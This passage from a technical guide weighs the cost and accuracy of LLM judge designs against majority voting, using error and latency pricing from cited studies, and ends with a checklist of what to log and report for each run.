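These prices are as uncertain as the gains. If the new design's true gain is anywhere between 0.8 and 7.2 points, each avoided error costs between about $0.18 and $1.60, so the difference between $0.32 and $0.28 is weak evidence on its own. These prices are also averages, and the marginal prices are higher. Going from three votes to five costs $0.35 per additional error avoided, and going from three votes to the new design costs $0.57.

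A new design deserves credit only for accuracy above the baseline curve. A gain that voting could match for the same money doesn't count, however large it looks beside a single call. If the design and the baseline are equally accurate, the cheaper one wins, with any development cost spread over the expected number of verdicts.

Under this rule, the three-call design gets no credit for its gain over a single call. The gain is probably real, but voting improves accuracy at least as much for the same compute. With 400 pairs and 11% disagreement, the design would have needed to score about 86% to be clearly above the curve at the compute it used.

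A tie needs a definition, and the price of an error supplies one. A more expensive design pays for itself only if

gain in accuracy > extra cost / price of an error

With the input charged once, the new design costs $0.0067 more than five votes. For a buyer who loses $0.30 per error, it would have to be 2.2 points more accurate to justify the extra cost, and any smaller advantage counts as a tie. Setting the margin this way before seeing the results also prevents the common mistake of accepting a cheaper design whenever a test shows no clear difference. If the test is small enough, every step down looks like a tie, and a buyer who accepts them all ends up back at a single call.

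### When errors cost more than tokens

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, argue that buyers worry too much about token prices. They add up everything in dollars:

total cost = token cost + price of latency × seconds + price of an error × error rate

A further term covers cases where the model declines to answer. For medical diagnosis, they estimate the price of an error from malpractice suits. They divide a $500,000 payout by 1,500, because data suggest that about one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a suit. This gives $333 per error, though they also give the figure as about $1,000. Counting harm to patients who never sue would raise the estimate. For a shopping site's search engine, they suggest about $1 per error.

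Here is the formula applied to the constructed example, leaving out latency and charging full price for every call.

| Price of an error | One call | Three votes | New design | Five votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $0.0255 | $0.0295 | $0.0342 | $0.0345 |
| $0.30 | $0.0695 | $0.0675 | $0.0702 | $0.0685 |
| $1 | $0.2235 | $0.2005 | $0.1962 | $0.1875 |
| $333 | $73.26 | $63.28 | $59.96 | $56.63 |

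The new design is never the cheapest option, at these or any other prices. One call is best when errors cost little. Five votes are best when errors cost a lot, so expensive errors justify spending more on voting, but not on the new design.

They do weaken the part of the rule that gives ties to the cheaper design. At $333 an error, a gap of 0.6 points is worth about $2 per item, over a hundred times the token cost of either design. The interval for the equal-cost gap also allows the new design to be 2.6 points better, which would be worth almost $9 per item. Such a buyer shouldn't accept a tie on 400 pairs. If the $38,000 study corrected a wrong choice that lost 0.6 points, it would pay for itself after about 18,000 verdicts. Testing more votes or a stronger model would probably be a better first step. Zellinger and Thomson recommend the most powerful model available for most serious work.

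Few judge errors cost that much, though, and the price of an error has to be based on what the judge is used for. One wrong label among thousands in a training set may cost a fraction of a cent, while an error by a judge that clears medical advice for release could be close to the $333 case.

### When voting stops improving

Voting has diminishing returns, as averaging did in Lail and Markham's experiment. If the plain rubric levelled off at 83.5%, no number of votes would reach 86%, and a design that did reach it would be worth considering even if it used as much compute as 20 votes.

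The rule already allows for this, because such a design would be above the curve. But the curve has to extend as far as the design's token count. In the constructed example, the curve stops at five votes, so the comparison with nine votes depends on the assumption that accuracy doesn't fall beyond five. More votes can lower accuracy, so the assumption needs testing.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a case in which a cheap method stopped improving. Scoring answers one at a time cost $2 to $7 for one semester's data, while comparing them in pairs cost $55 to $105. As the researchers increased the share of items judged, prediction errors fell only for the pairwise method. This pattern would justify an expensive judge, but the researchers varied the number of items rather than the number of votes on each, so the result doesn't rule out a gain from repeated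 scoring.

### Waiting time

Voting usually has lower latency. If each call in the constructed example takes three seconds, five votes sent in parallel take little more than three seconds, while the new design's three sequential calls take nine. At $1 a minute, the price that Zellinger and Thomson suggest for medical note-taking, the six extra seconds cost $0.10, about six times the new design's token cost. The delay costs nothing for a job that runs overnight.

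Putting a price on latency can change which design is best. Zellinger and Thomson found that, on difficult mathematics problems, reasoning models were worth their cost once an error cost more than $0.01. That threshold rose to $10 when they priced latency at $10 a minute.

Measured times also depend on how many requests run at once. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took 6,298 seconds to answer Rao and Callison-Burch's 5,003 single-criterion requests, but 10,026 seconds to answer 1,021 whole-rubric requests. The single-criterion run sent up to 32 requests at a time and the whole-rubric run sent eight, so the times don't show which way of judging is faster.

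### When the verdict is not the product

Some designs produce output that a vote can't, such as a claim-splitting judge's list of the unsupported statements in an answer, which an editor can use to fix it. Mirzaei points out that majority voting needs outputs that can be compared for equality. Voting can therefore serve as a baseline for verdicts but not for critiques or claim lists.

A buyer who needs the lists should pay for them, but should judge their value by whether they are correct and whether people use them, not by the accuracy of the verdict. The buyer may not need a list for every item. In the constructed example, running the plain rubric on everything and the new design only on the 20% of items that somebody will read would cost $0.0035 + 0.2 × $0.0162 = $0.0067 per item, about 42% of the cost of running the new design on everything.

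### What to log and report

A later reader should be able to recalculate the cost with new prices and repeat the statistics with a different test. Both require records that are hard to recover after the run. *SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models from preference data, multiplies the cost of a judging run by a factor for retries. It also recommends recording the date of the price list and whether the rates are standard, batch or cached, because both can change the total.

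Cost estimates from software need checking against the bill. Rao and Callison-Burch's software estimated $0.91 for DeepSeek's whole-rubric run, but the bill was $3.40. The estimate was low partly because the software priced output tokens at less than half the list price.

Temperature belongs in the log too, even when it is zero. Lail and Markham found that averaging eight scores at temperature zero raised accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1%, so the judge's outputs still varied.

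For each run, log:

- the exact model identifier, date, region and service level
- the full prompts, including the order of their parts, and the temperature, reasoning setting and output cap
- for every call, the item, the stage, and the tokens in each class: uncached input, cache writes, cached input, visible output and reasoning
- start and end times, and the number of requests running at once
- failed calls, retries and unreadable verdicts
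- every individual verdict, including each vote and each answer order

In the write-up, report:

- accuracy and cost for a single plain call, for the new design, and for repeated sampling up to at least the new design's cost
- mean tokens by class, the prices used and their date, the billing mode and the total on the bill
- the number of items that only one design got right, in each direction, with a confidence interval for the gap at equal cost
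- the smallest gap that the test could detect and, for any claim of a tie, the margin
- how both sides handled ties, answer orders and cached input
- how often each optional step ran and how often it changed the verdict
- how many prompts each side tried, on which labelled items, and what that development cost
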